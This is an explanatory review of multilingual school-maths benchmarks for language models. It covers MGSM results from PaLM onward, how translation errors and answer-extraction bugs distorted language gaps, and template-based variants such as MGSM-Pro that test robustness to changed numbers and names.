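| Condition | PaLM, average | GPT-3, average | GPT-3, Swahili | GPT-3, Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 18.6 | 11.7 | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| Native reasoning | 48.1 | 26.4 | 11.2 | 6.4 |
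| English reasoning | 51.3 | 31.6 | 20.8 | 9.6 |
| Translation first | 55.0 | 45.6 | 37.6 | 41.2 |

The difference between the last two rows suggests that GPT-3 often couldn't read the questions. In Telugu it solved 0.4% of the problems (one of 250) with native reasoning, 5.6% with English reasoning and 42.8% after translation. PaLM's Telugu score rose by only 2.8 points after translation.

GPT-3 did poorly partly because its limit of 2,048 tokens per prompt left room for fewer exemplars in some languages. With PaLM's way of splitting text, an average exemplar took 95 tokens in English and 199 in Telugu. GPT-3 received only one exemplar in Russian, Thai, Telugu and Bengali, four in Japanese, five in Chinese and six in the remaining languages. Judging by PaLM, the number of exemplars matters a good deal. With native reasoning, PaLM's average rose from 38.9% with one exemplar to 48.1% with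 six, and its Bengali score rose from 34.0% to 46.0%.

The missing exemplars can't fully explain the differences in scores between languages, though. GPT-3 solved 28.4% of the Russian problems with one exemplar, but only 11.2% of the Swahili problems with six.

### The weak link with training data

PaLM's training text contained about 550 times as much French as Bengali, yet with native reasoning it solved 46.4% of the French problems and 46.0% of the Bengali ones. It averaged 47.9% across the six high-resource languages other than English and 44.9% across the four low-resource ones. Shi and colleagues concluded that a large model's ability to reason in a language may not depend mainly on how much training text it had in that language, and that models can transfer some of what they learn from high-resource languages to others.

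Languages with more training text still tended to do better. Across the ten languages, the rank correlation between amount of training text and accuracy was about 0.6 for native reasoning and about 0.8 for English reasoning. Swahili had the least training text and the lowest accuracy. But the differences in accuracy were small compared with the enormous differences in the amount of text.

This finding also rests on PaLM alone. GPT-3 averaged 34.7% in the same six high-resource languages and 7.2% in the four low-resource ones. Its handicap in exemplars mostly affected the low-resource languages, so the true gap was probably smaller than 27.5 points, but it was unlikely to be as small as PaLM's 3 points.

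The type of problem may matter too. School word problems use simple sentences and a small vocabulary, and the numbers look the same in every language. A model that knows little Bengali may still work out what a question about chocolates means. If so, PaLM's MGSM scores are less useful for predicting how well it would do on a Bengali text with harder words.

### Larger models did better with the same text

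Shi and colleagues also compared three sizes of PaLM, with native reasoning and six exemplars. "High-resource" in the table again leaves out English.

| Parameters | English | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 6.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 62 billion | 30.4 | 22.7 | 13.2 | 9.6 | 13.6 |
| 540 billion | 62.4 | 47.9 | 44.9 | 35.2 | 46.0 |

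All three models were trained on the same amount of text in each language, so the largest model's better results in Bengali can't be due to more Bengali text. Shi and colleagues called multilingual reasoning an emergent ability, meaning one that appears only when models reach a certain size. Between the models with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, the average score for the low-resource languages more than tripled and nearly reached the high-resource average.

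However, the gap with English barely changed for Bengali, from 16.8 points at 62 billion parameters to 16.4 at 540 billion, and it grew for Swahili, from 20.8 to 27.2 points. Whether larger models perform more equally across languages therefore depends on which languages one compares.

### Which language should the exemplars be in?

Someone testing a model in Swahili may not have any solved Swahili problems to put in the prompt. Shi and colleagues tried substituting either six solved problems in English or a fixed set of six with one each in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The table shows PaLM's scores when it reasoned in English.

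| Language of the question | Exemplars in the same language | Exemplars in six languages | Exemplars in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 62.4 | 57.6 | 62.4 |
| Spanish | 58.0 | 53.2 | 50.4 |
| Russian | 55.6 | 48.0 | 23.6 |
| Thai | 49.6 | 46.8 | 17.2 |
| Bengali | 46.4 | 48.4 | 34.4 |
| Swahili | 44.4 | 43.6 | 24.8 |
| Average of all 11 | 51.3 | 48.7 | 34.7 |

With English exemplars, the average fell from 51.3% to 34.7%. That average includes English, whose score can't change, so the drop for the other ten languages was larger, from about 50% to 32%.

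The mixed set did almost as well as exemplars in the language of the question, even for languages missing from the set. PaLM solved 46.8% of the Thai problems with the mixed set and 17.2% with English exemplars, although neither set contained any Thai. One possible reason is that the mixed set, unlike the English set, includes non-English questions with English solutions. Shi and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

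Scarcity of training text doesn't explain the pattern either. With English exemplars, PaLM's score fell by 32 points in Russian and 12 in Bengali, though its training data contained almost 90 times as much Russian as Bengali. An evaluator who used only English exemplars would have concluded that PaLM was very poor at maths in Russian, when it could solve more than half of the problems with a different prompt.

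### Beyond arithmetic

Shi and colleagues also tested PaLM on XCOPA, the cause-and-effect test, in 11 languages. With four examples and reasoning in English, PaLM averaged 89.9%, compared with 83.7% when it answered directly and 76.1% for the best earlier system. It scored only 66.8% in Quechua, on a test where guessing would score 50%.

Reasoning didn't help on every task. On XL-WiC, where the model decides whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, PaLM's average fell from 66.7% with direct answers to 63.2% with English reasoning. Shi and colleagues suggest that their prompts may not have been the best, and the task may not need several steps of reasoning.

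### How models outgrew the test

Three years later, much smaller models were scoring far higher. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) listed MGSM scores of 78.4% for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 88.2% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and 89.3% for OpenAI's o3-mini. PaLM-540B, which has 60 times as many parameters as Gemma 2 9B, had a best average of 55.0%. The prompts differed, so the exact difference between the scores means little, but a change of prompt alone is unlikely to account for the 23 points between Gemma and PaLM.

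Son and colleagues concluded that recent models saturate MGSM, meaning that the best models score so high that the test can no longer be used to distinguish between them. They turned to competition problems instead.

Vals AI, a company that tests commercial models, stopped testing new models on MGSM because of saturation and archived the results from its leaderboard, *MGSM* (2026). In the last update, on 9 January 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was first with 95.20%. Of the 75 entries, 42 scored above 90%, including an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 90.69%.

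Vals AI gives the model no worked examples. It instructs the model, in the language of the question, to give its reasoning and then put the answer on a separate line after the word "Answer:".

The same model took first and second place, with and without extended reasoning, and its two scores differ by 0.44 points, or 12 answers out of 2,750. The margin of error on the top score would be about 0.8 points on either side even if all 2,750 items were unrelated, but they include translations of the same problems. Price is not a reliable guide to the scores. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 92.44% at less than a twentieth of the price of Claude Opus 4.5.

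Some differences on the leaderboard are hard to explain by mathematical ability. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 90.87% without extended reasoning and 86.04% with it, and Claude Sonnet 4 also scored lower with it. Longer reasoning is unlikely to make a model worse at school arithmetic, so the lower scores may have another cause, such as answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

Although the average score is saturated, scores still differ between languages. They were lowest in Bengali, where no model scored above 90.40%. Vals AI attributes such differences to the imbalance of languages in the training data, but mistakes in the test's translations can also lower scores.

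### Why base models still take the test

DeepSeek still uses MGSM for its base models. A base model has finished pre-training, in which it learns to continue text, but has not yet gone through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), from the Chinese company Baidu, announces the release of such a model for other developers to train further.

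*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares two new base models with the previous one. All three received eight examples for MGSM and eight for GSM8K, the English test that MGSM's problems come from.

| Base model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | MGSM, 8-shot | GSM8K, 8-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 81.3 | 91.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 85.7 | 90.8 |
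| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 84.4 | 92.6 |

These scores are lower than those on Vals AI's leaderboard, even though the models are recent and the prompts include examples. The most direct comparison is for DeepSeek V3.2, whose base model scored 81.3% and whose finished model scored 90.87% without extended reasoning. The two tests used different prompts and scoring programs, so post-training may not account for all of the 9.6-point difference.

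There are good reasons to expect a difference, though. A base model hasn't learned to follow instructions such as "give the reasoning steps first", so the evaluator has to show it the format through exemplars. It then tends to copy their style, including short solutions without any checking. DeepSeek rewards its models for good solutions during post-training, which gives them practice at this kind of task. The eight exemplars only partly make up for the training that the base model hasn't had.

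The lower scores are useful because they leave room for improvement to show, and developers can compare pre-training methods before post-training affects the results. PaLM in 2022 was also a pre-trained model that learned the format from exemplars, so its 48.1% or 51.3% is more comparable to DeepSeek's figures than to Vals AI's.

MGSM's small size limits such comparisons too. V4-Flash beat the much larger V4-Pro by 1.3 points on MGSM but lost to it by 1.8 on GSM8K. DeepSeek treats scores as equal only if they are within 0.3 points of each other. At 85% accuracy, an MGSM score has a margin of error of about 1.3 points if all 2,750 items count as independent, and 4.4 points if only the 250 original problems do. V4-Flash's lead on MGSM could easily be due to chance.

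Researchers who train smaller models also use MGSM. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), which studies a reinforcement-learning method in many languages, includes it in tests of base models before and after training. The paper averages MGSM scores with scores on the lowest level of PolyMath, a newer multilingual maths test, under the heading "Easy Math".

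## How much of the language gap on MGSM comes from the test itself?

In November 2025, Peter and colleagues at Google tested eleven recent models on MGSM. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English, 95.2% in Swahili and 80.0% in French, although models have far more French than Swahili to learn from. Eight of the eleven models did worse in French than in Swahili. The team traced most of the discrepancy to some translations that had changed the problems and a scoring program that had misread correct answers. After they fixed both faults, GPT-5 scored 98.4% in French.

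They ran the test with a public program from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions and benchmarks. Its prompt, written in the language of the question, tells the model to reason first and then write a whole number on the last line, after a word such as "Réponse:". Each model answered every question once, without worked examples.

### Translations that changed the problem

Professionals translated MGSM's problems, but some translations have different answers from the English originals. In one problem a glass costs $5, "but every second glass costs only 60% of the price". The German version has "jedes weitere Glas", which means "each additional glass". Four glasses cost $16 under the English rule and $14 under the German one, so a correct answer to the German question is marked wrong.

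Peter and colleagues list other German examples. A question about how many girls are *not* in the girl scouts became one about how many are. An orange that costs 5 less than a watermelon became one that costs "5 times less". An instruction to round prices to the nearest dollar became one to round them up.

They also found problems in the English originals and reworded 22 of the 250 questions (8.8%), mostly to remove ambiguities. In one question, Adrien earns 30% more than Lylah, but the expected answer, $95,200, is right only if Lylah earns 30% less than Adrien. With the original wording, the correct answer is about $99,077. Another question introduces Kim's business but asks how much profit Lucas will make. A third asks how many fish two people caught, and the expected answer counts starfish as fish.

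### Answers that the program misread

The Kaggle program finds the answer word, deletes all commas in the text after it and takes the last number. It treats a dot as a decimal point and drops zeros at the end of the decimals. These rules suit English, where 2,000 is two thousand, but a model writing in French may separate thousands with a dot or a space and use a comma for decimals.

The replacement takes the last number anywhere in the response, drops two final zeros after a comma or dot (assuming they are cents), and removes all remaining commas, dots and spaces. The table shows the results of running both programs' published code on the same answers.

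| The model writes | It means | Kaggle program reads | New program reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2000 | 2000 | 2000 |
| 2.000 | 2000 | 2 | 2000 |
| 2 000 | 2000 | 000 | 2000 |
| 18,00 | 18 | 1800 | 18 |
| 18.0 | 18 | 18 | 180 |

The last row is a case where the new program does worse. Peter and colleagues admit that such cases are easy to construct and say that anyone using the program on another task should revise it. The program works on MGSM because all the answers are whole numbers.

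Models often wrote their Bengali answers in Bengali digits, so ১৮ didn't match the expected "18". The new method also converts each Bengali digit to its Arabic equivalent. Models rarely used local digits in the other languages.

### The French gap, step by step

The table separates the effects of the two repairs on GPT-5's scores.

| Questions | Answer extraction | English | French | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
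| original | Kaggle | 97.6 | 80.0 | 17.6 |
| original | improved | 97.6 | 90.0 | 7.6 |
| corrected | Kaggle | 99.6 | 88.0 | 11.6 |
| corrected | improved | 99.6 | 98.4 | 1.2 |

On the original test, GPT-5 got 200 of the 250 French questions right. Better extraction alone added 25 correct answers, and corrected questions alone added 20. Together they added 46, about the sum of the two, so the faults mostly affected different questions. Fixing only the translations would still have left a gap of 11.6 points.

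The final gap is three questions. Even if GPT-5 had solved those three in English but not in French, and its results had matched on every other question, a split that uneven would happen by chance one time in four.

The scoring program mattered much less in most other languages. In German, Russian, Chinese and Thai, better answer extraction changed no score for any of the eleven models, even though German also uses dots for thousands and commas for decimals. All of the improvement in those four languages came from correcting the questions. In Japanese, GPT-5 rose from 91.2% to 100% from the corrected questions alone.

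### Bengali digits and a misleading ranking

The largest single error affected Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion parameters. In Bengali, it scored 45.2% on the original test, 44.0% with corrected questions, 86.4% with better extraction and 91.2% with both repairs.

The original scores also put the models in the wrong order. Gemma 3 12B, which is less than half the size, scored 74.0% in Bengali, much higher than the larger model. After the repairs, the larger model led by 91.2% to 85.6%. Its original score was apparently lower only because it used Bengali digits more often.

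A model's choice of digits can also vary between runs. The new extraction method raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's Bengali score by 1.2 points on the original questions and 7.2 points on the corrected ones. Correcting the wording is unlikely to affect which digits a model uses, so the difference is probably due to chance, since each model answered each question only once.

### The gaps that remain

The table gives each model's largest gap, with the language in which it occurred, before and after both repairs.

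| Model | Largest gap on the original test | Largest gap after both repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.2 (French) | 0.8 (Bengali, French) |
| GPT-5 | 17.6 (French) | 1.2 (French, Swahili) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.4 (French) | 1.6 (Thai) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.4 (Telugu) | 5.6 (Telugu) |
| GPT-5 Nano | 17.6 (Telugu) | 7.6 (Telugu) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.2 (Bengali) | 8.8 (Bengali) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 20.4 (Bengali) | 12.0 (Swahili) |
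| GPT-OSS 20B | 22.0 (Swahili) | 18.4 (Swahili) |

The gap has almost disappeared for the three strongest models, but not for the smaller ones. Even after the repairs, GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili. That difference of 46 questions is far too large to be chance. Its French gap, by contrast, shrank from 13.2 to 2.0 points. Gemma 3 27B solved every English question, so each of its 22 errors in Bengali must be due to the language, a remaining fault in the Bengali version or a random mistake.

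Peter and colleagues conclude that bad test data was the main obstacle for strong models, while weaker models may be held back by poor reasoning across languages or too little non-English training text.

In 2022, Google's PaLM scored 27 points lower in Swahili than in English. The two corrections can't account for most of that gap, because together they raised the eleven models' Swahili scores by only 3 to 7 points. PaLM's problem was mostly with Swahili, or with reasoning in it.

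For the best current models, however, the test's faults limit the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 99.5% over the 11 languages on the corrected test, but 92.7% on the original test with the Kaggle program. The best score on the leaderboard that Vals AI archived in January 2026 was 95.2%. If Vals AI used the original translations, almost all the questions that the leading models still missed may have had wrong reference answers.

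### Did the repairs make the test too easy?

The team released the corrected test as MGSM-Rev2. One objection to their method is that they looked for bad translations among the questions models got wrong. When most of the strong models got a translated question wrong, Gemini 2.5 Pro translated it again and checked that the new version kept all the relevant facts. If the models still failed on the new version, the team repeated the process or reworded the English original.

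This procedure almost guarantees high scores for strong models. Suppose a Telugu question is correct but hard because it contains a rare word. If most models fail it, the procedure replaces it with a version they can solve, just as it would replace a mistranslation. This would remove a real difference between languages along with those caused by translation errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's perfect scores in German, Japanese and Thai are partly due to this selection.

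It also leaves errors in place when models can still infer the intended meaning. In one German translation, a man walks on Thursday instead of Tuesday. Most models worked out what was meant and solved the problem, so the team found the error only by reading the question. Nobody knows how many similar errors remain.

The team had Gemini 2.5 Flash sort their changes into six types. The most common was better clarity and precision, ahead of corrections to numbers and facts. Clearer wording may repair a vague translation, but it may also make a fair question easier.

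Several results suggest that the translation errors are nevertheless real and account for much of the improvement:

- The selection problem doesn't apply to answer extraction, which changed how a program read the responses and left the questions alone. Extraction accounts for 10 of the 18.4 points that GPT-5 gained in French, and for 41 of the 46 that Gemma 3 27B gained in Bengali.
- Anyone who reads German can check that "are in the girl scouts" is not the same as "are not in the girl scouts".
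- If the repairs had mainly removed real language difficulties, low-resource languages should have gained most. Averaged over the eleven models, Japanese gained 8.1 points, but Swahili only 4.9 and Thai 3.9. Telugu did gain as much as Japanese.
- Thai and Russian, which had the most translators (five and three), gained least among the languages where extraction made little or no difference. This is what one would expect if the gains came from individual translators' mistakes, though seven languages are too few to be sure.

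The Japanese results are the hardest to explain without translation errors. Models from four companies scored between 81% and 92%, and all gained 6 to 10 points when the questions changed. They had solved nearly all of the same problems in English, so the maths was not too hard for them.

Peter and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. Their method can miss an ambiguous question if models reach the expected answer by chance, and it works only on tests that some models can already nearly solve. They think any advantage Gemini gets from having done the translation is negligible, since all strong models solve almost all the questions. That answers the worry that the test is unfair to Gemini's rivals, but text written by one language model could still be easier for all language models than text written by a person. They also warn against directly comparing scores on the corrected test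 with older scores, because the new English wording may have changed the difficulty.

They also caution that models may have memorised the English problems from training data, since these have been public for years. If the English problems have leaked into training data more than the versions in other languages, the measured gap would be larger than the real one. But the gap closed without any change to the models, so leaks can't have been its main cause in the strongest ones.

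In a stricter check, bilingual speakers would compare all 2,500 translations with the originals without knowing which ones the models had failed. The team chose its semi-automatic method because such a check is slow and expensive.

### Translation errors marked without regard to the models' answers

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) avoids the selection problem by marking translation errors whether or not models failed the questions. It uses EU20, a set of English tests that DeepL machine-translated into 20 official EU languages. The questions it checks come from GSM8K and two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, MMLU and ARC. In one GSM8K item, the Slovenian translation changed feet to metres, which made the calculation wrong, and a model that had solved the English version failed the Slovenian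 one.

Four language models marked the errors in 651 translated questions, and eight other models provided 4,993 answers to them. Thellmann and colleagues then estimated how much an error lowers the chance of a correct answer with a logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=aT+bS+cE+K$$

*p* is the probability that the model answers the translated question correctly, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds. *T* is 1 if the translation contains at least one marked error, *S* is 1 if the English original has a problem, and *E* is 1 if the same model solved the English version. *K* stands for the effects of the language, test and model, and the regression estimates the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. The formula compares questions with and without translation errors while accounting for how hard the English original is.

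Answers were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to be correct when the translation had a marked error, depending on which model had marked the errors. Among questions that the answering model had solved in English, the drop was 6 to 11 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found at least one error in the translations behind 63% of the answers, and the drop for the errors it marked was 6.76 points, so the overall loss was about 0.63 × 6.76 = 4.3 points. Problems in the English originals seemed to lower the chance of a correct answer by 3.5 to 3.8 points, but these estimates were too uncertain to rule out zero.

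An average loss of 4.3 points is close to what MGSM's corrected questions restored in several languages, though DeepL made these translations and people made MGSM's. The error marks are only roughly reliable. Professional translators marked 225 items in nine languages, and GPT-5.2's agreement with them was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. None of the other automatic markers reached 0.3. Random marking mistakes would tend to make the estimated loss too small. Question length could make it too large, because long questions give a translator more chances to make mistakes and may also be harder in any language, and the formula only partly allows for that. Thellmann and colleagues stress that they measured an association, not a cause.

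They also estimated how the eight models would have ranked without translation errors, and the order hardly changed. Wrong translations seem to lower every model's score by a similar amount, while extraction errors affect some models more than others because they depend on how each model usually writes numbers. In French on the original MGSM, DeepSeek V3 was 11.2 points ahead of GPT-5. Better extraction alone reduced its lead to 1.2 points.

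Machine translation doesn't always lower scores. Thellmann and colleagues cite Plaza and colleagues (2024), who found that mistranslations in a Spanish version of MMLU lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 6% to 13%, and Choenni and colleagues (2024), who found that machine-translated tests can overestimate models' abilities, especially in low-resource languages. The XTREME team's earlier check on XNLI had also suggested this.

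### Faults in tests written in the language itself

Tests that weren't translated can also contain faulty questions. *Test Set Quality in Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Kranti, Bernier-Colborne and colleagues, 2025) checked the French and Telugu parts of INCLUDE, a multiple-choice test built from real exam questions in each language. Two native speakers per language read every question, regardless of how models had answered it. Removing the faulty ones left 327 of 419 French questions and 286 of 548 Telugu ones.

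The faults differed by language. The Telugu test contained 201 questions that were wholly or partly in English. In French, the most common problems were questions with several defensible answers (29) and questions about France that didn't mention France (27).

Ten models then took both versions, and all of them scored higher on the cleaned one, by 3.0 to 9.2 points in French and 0.5 to 9.5 points in Telugu. For GPT-4o, cleaning raised the French score by 9.2 points and the Telugu score by only 3.2, so the gap between the two languages grew from about 16 points to 22. The gap shrank for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which gained more in Telugu. Faults in a test can therefore make a language gap look smaller or larger than it is.

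These results are less clear-cut than the French ones on MGSM. The French and Telugu questions are different, so any difference in scores may come from their subjects. The team also removed a Telugu question if one reader doubted it, but removed a French question only if both readers agreed. They deleted faulty questions instead of repairing them, so the remaining ones may have been easier. When they repeated the check on 500 questions from MILU, another Telugu exam test, they kept 385, and the scores changed by between −1.7 and +4.4 points.

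### Equal maths scores don't mean equal language skills

Even with perfect translation and scoring, it would be unclear what a small gap on a maths test means. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, argue that such tests mostly measure maths. They ranked three open-weight models, each with and without extended reasoning, by their scores on MT-AIME24, a set of translated competition problems. On a scale from −1 to 1, this ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the models' ranking on a similar competition in English. Its correlation with their ranking by user votes on the chat comparison site LMArena was −0.09, or practically none.

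Skorobogat and colleagues also sorted the errors of one model, Qwen3-235B with extended reasoning, by hand. In French, Russian and Thai, every error on MT-AIME24 came from faulty reasoning rather than from misunderstanding the question. If models understand the wording of a maths problem in all of these languages, we should expect a gap near zero, and such a gap is little evidence of how well they write.

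Six scores from three model families are weak evidence for the claim about users' votes. Wu and colleagues compared 30 models and found that MGSM scores agreed well with users' votes. Part of that agreement may arise because the models varied widely in strength, since a much stronger model tends to score higher on every measure. Skorobogat and colleagues chose models of similar strength to avoid this effect.

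To measure language skill more directly, they had models translate 200 English texts through a chain of four languages and back into English. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compared each result with the original and subtracted points for errors. A translation passed if it kept at least 80 of 100 points. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp without extended reasoning passed 81.3% of the time on chains of high-resource languages, but only 1.5% of the time on a chain of Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic. An earlier model in the same series, DeepSeek V3, had scored 95.2% in Swahili on the corrected MGSM.

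The comparison is harsh on Swahili, because one bad step spoils the whole chain, and Hausa or Amharic may have caused the failures. The method is also known to miss clumsy or impolite wording in the middle of a chain, which can disappear in the final English, so a good score doesn't guarantee good text in every language along the way. But MGSM's only African language is Swahili, so a model can close every gap on it and still be nearly useless for translating into languages that millions of people speak, such as Hausa and Amharic.

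## Do models still succeed when the numbers and names are changed?

The English problems that were translated to make MGSM have been public since 2021, so models' training text may contain the problems and their answers. A model that has memorised them can correctly answer 18 dollars to the problem about Janet's ducks and still fail on a new problem that needs the same steps. A high score on the original questions could therefore come from memorisation or from reasoning.

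Researchers can check whether a model has memorised an answer by changing the question. If Janet's ducks lay 23 eggs instead of 16, the memorised answer is wrong and the model has to calculate the new one. To make many versions, researchers write templates. A template consists of a question with slots for names and numbers, a formula for the answer, and rules that exclude absurd cases, such as selling a negative number of eggs. A program fills the slots and calculates each answer.

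### The English test that started it

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and produced 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models with eight examples in the prompt. Most did worse on the new versions, but the size of the drop varied widely. Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% on the originals to 79.1% on the new versions, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The team suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into the models' training text.

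Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected that the score on the original questions is uncertain. With 100 questions, a score of 87% has a margin of error of more than 6 points on either side, but Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated it as exact in their significance test. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They argue that anyone who understands a school problem should solve every version of it, so variation between versions is a sign of weak reasoning. Even if so, the size of the drop is no less uncertain.

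They also added sentences that sound relevant but aren't. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted those five from the total. On questions like this, o1-preview, a stronger OpenAI model, scored 77.4%, compared with 96.0% on the original questions.

### One problem as a template

*MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to four high-resource languages (English, Chinese, French and Japanese) and five low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Twi, a language of Ghana). The original questions come from MGSM and AfriMGSM, which has the same problems in African languages. The team made templates for 248 of MGSM's 250 questions, leaving out two that have no digits to replace because they give every quantity in words.

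In the template for the duck problem, a woman's ducks lay *x* eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for *y* dollars each, so she earns (*x* − 3 − 4) × *y* dollars. The three and the four stay the same because the question spells them out as words. The new values in this table are invented.

| Version | Name | Eggs per day (*x*) | Price (*y*) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
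| Original | Janet | 16 | $2 | 9 × 2 = 18 |
| First new instance | Zainabu | 23 | $3 | 16 × 3 = 48 |
| Second new instance | Amina | 31 | $4 | 24 × 4 = 96 |

MGSM-Pro has six variants of each question, which change the names, the numbers or both, with or without adding an irrelevant sentence. For the duck problem, that sentence is "Janet's uncle brings 41 apples to her every week." Each variant has five instances, which gives 1,240 questions per variant in each language and 66,960 in total.

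Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, marked the slots in the existing translations, and native speakers corrected its work. They changed fewer than 10% of the templates in Chinese, French and Japanese, but 67% to 72% in the five African languages. A program then checked that each template had the same slots as the English one. The native speakers also supplied local names, such as Zainabu in place of MGSM's Carla in the Swahili version.

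The team gave the models no examples and asked them to reason step by step in English, ending with the answer. It turned off extended reasoning, often called "thinking", except in five models that don't allow this, where it used the lowest setting.

### New names cost little, new numbers a lot

The table shows accuracy in percent for eight of the 18 models. The first four columns of scores are averages over the nine languages.

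| Model | Originals | New names | New numbers | New numbers and irrelevant sentence | Twi, originals | Twi, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 90.2 | 89.1 | 86.2 | 85.4 | 77.8 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.4 | 84.7 | 72.7 | 71.1 | 65.3 | 51.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.9 | 83.6 | 76.5 | 74.6 | 52.8 | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 80.6 | 79.5 | 74.2 | 70.3 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5 | 79.1 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 41.9 | 31.5 |
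| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.1 | 78.9 | 74.2 | 71.4 | 44.8 | 39.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.6 | 71.7 | 59.2 | 54.7 | 18.1 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 51.8 | 52.3 | 34.8 | 27.9 | 14.9 | 8.5 |

Changing the names moved these averages by about a point at most. Changing the numbers lowered them by 4 points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and by 17 for Llama 3 70B. Adding the irrelevant sentence lowered them by another 1 to 7 points. That is a much smaller drop than in the kiwi experiment, probably because a remark about an uncle's apples is easier to ignore than one about the size of the kiwis.

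Only some models were less robust in low-resource languages, though Xu and colleagues conclude this about models in general. When the numbers were changed, Gemini 3.0 Pro lost an average of 2.3 points in the four high-resource languages and 5.4 in the five low-resource ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 13 points in both groups. Gemma 3 27B lost more in the high-resource languages (14.1 points) than in the low-resource ones (11.2), partly because its score in Twi was already low. Much of the paper's argument relies on relative drops, which make a 14-point loss look larger when a model starts at 65% than when it starts at 97%.

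Changing the numbers can leave the language gap almost unchanged. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap between English and Twi was 31.5 points with the original numbers and 31.6 with new ones.

### The ranking changes too

Xu and colleagues ranked the models again on the variant with new names, new numbers and an irrelevant sentence. Gemini 3.0 Pro stayed first, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from third to seventh and GPT-OSS 120B rose from tenth to sixth. The order also depends on the languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash was third in the low-resource languages and twelfth in the high-resource ones, while GPT-OSS 120B was ninth in the low-resource languages and third in the high-resource ones.

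The team recommends at least five instances per question. Going from three instances to five roughly halved the confidence intervals, and ten instances gave nearly the same ranking as five. However, these intervals appear to cover only the differences between sets of instances, not the uncertainty from the choice of the 248 questions. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026), a similar test with 100 templates in 15 languages and 20 instances of each, measured both and found that the choice of templates accounted for 93% of the variance that remained in a score. Five instances may be enough to average out luck in the choice of numbers, but separating two models of similar strength takes more questions.

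### What kind of mistakes do models make?

To find out why models fail, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort the errors two models made on the questions with new numbers. The error types, which can overlap, are misunderstanding the language, faulty logic and wrong arithmetic. The table gives the percentage of questions with each type of error.

| Language | Linguistic, DeepSeek V3 | Linguistic, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Logical, DeepSeek V3 | Logical, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Arithmetic, DeepSeek V3 | Arithmetic, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
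|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.2 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| Swahili | 7.2 | 4.8 | 12.8 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| Yoruba | 39.6 | 18.4 | 31.2 | 15.6 | 6.0 | 11.2 |
| Twi | 62.0 | 39.2 | 52.4 | 30.0 | 3.2 | 10.8 |

DeepSeek V3's linguistic errors rise from 1.2% in English to 62.0% in Twi, while its arithmetic errors stay between 2.4% and 6.0% in all nine languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash makes fewer linguistic errors than DeepSeek V3 in Twi, but two to four times as many arithmetic errors in most languages. These error rates fit Gemini's higher ranking in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. In low-resource languages, it interprets questions better than most other models. In high-resource languages, nearly every model interprets the questions correctly, so Gemini's arithmetic errors lower its rank more.

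An LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' text, may sort errors unreliably. Two people per language checked GPT-5.4's error labels for Gemini 2.5 Flash in Chinese and Yoruba and agreed with 91% to 100% of them. But they were reviewing the judge's labels, which tends to produce more agreement than labelling independently. In Twi, GPT-5.4 found a linguistic error in about as many answers as DeepSeek V3 got wrong, so the label does little to distinguish one wrong answer from another.

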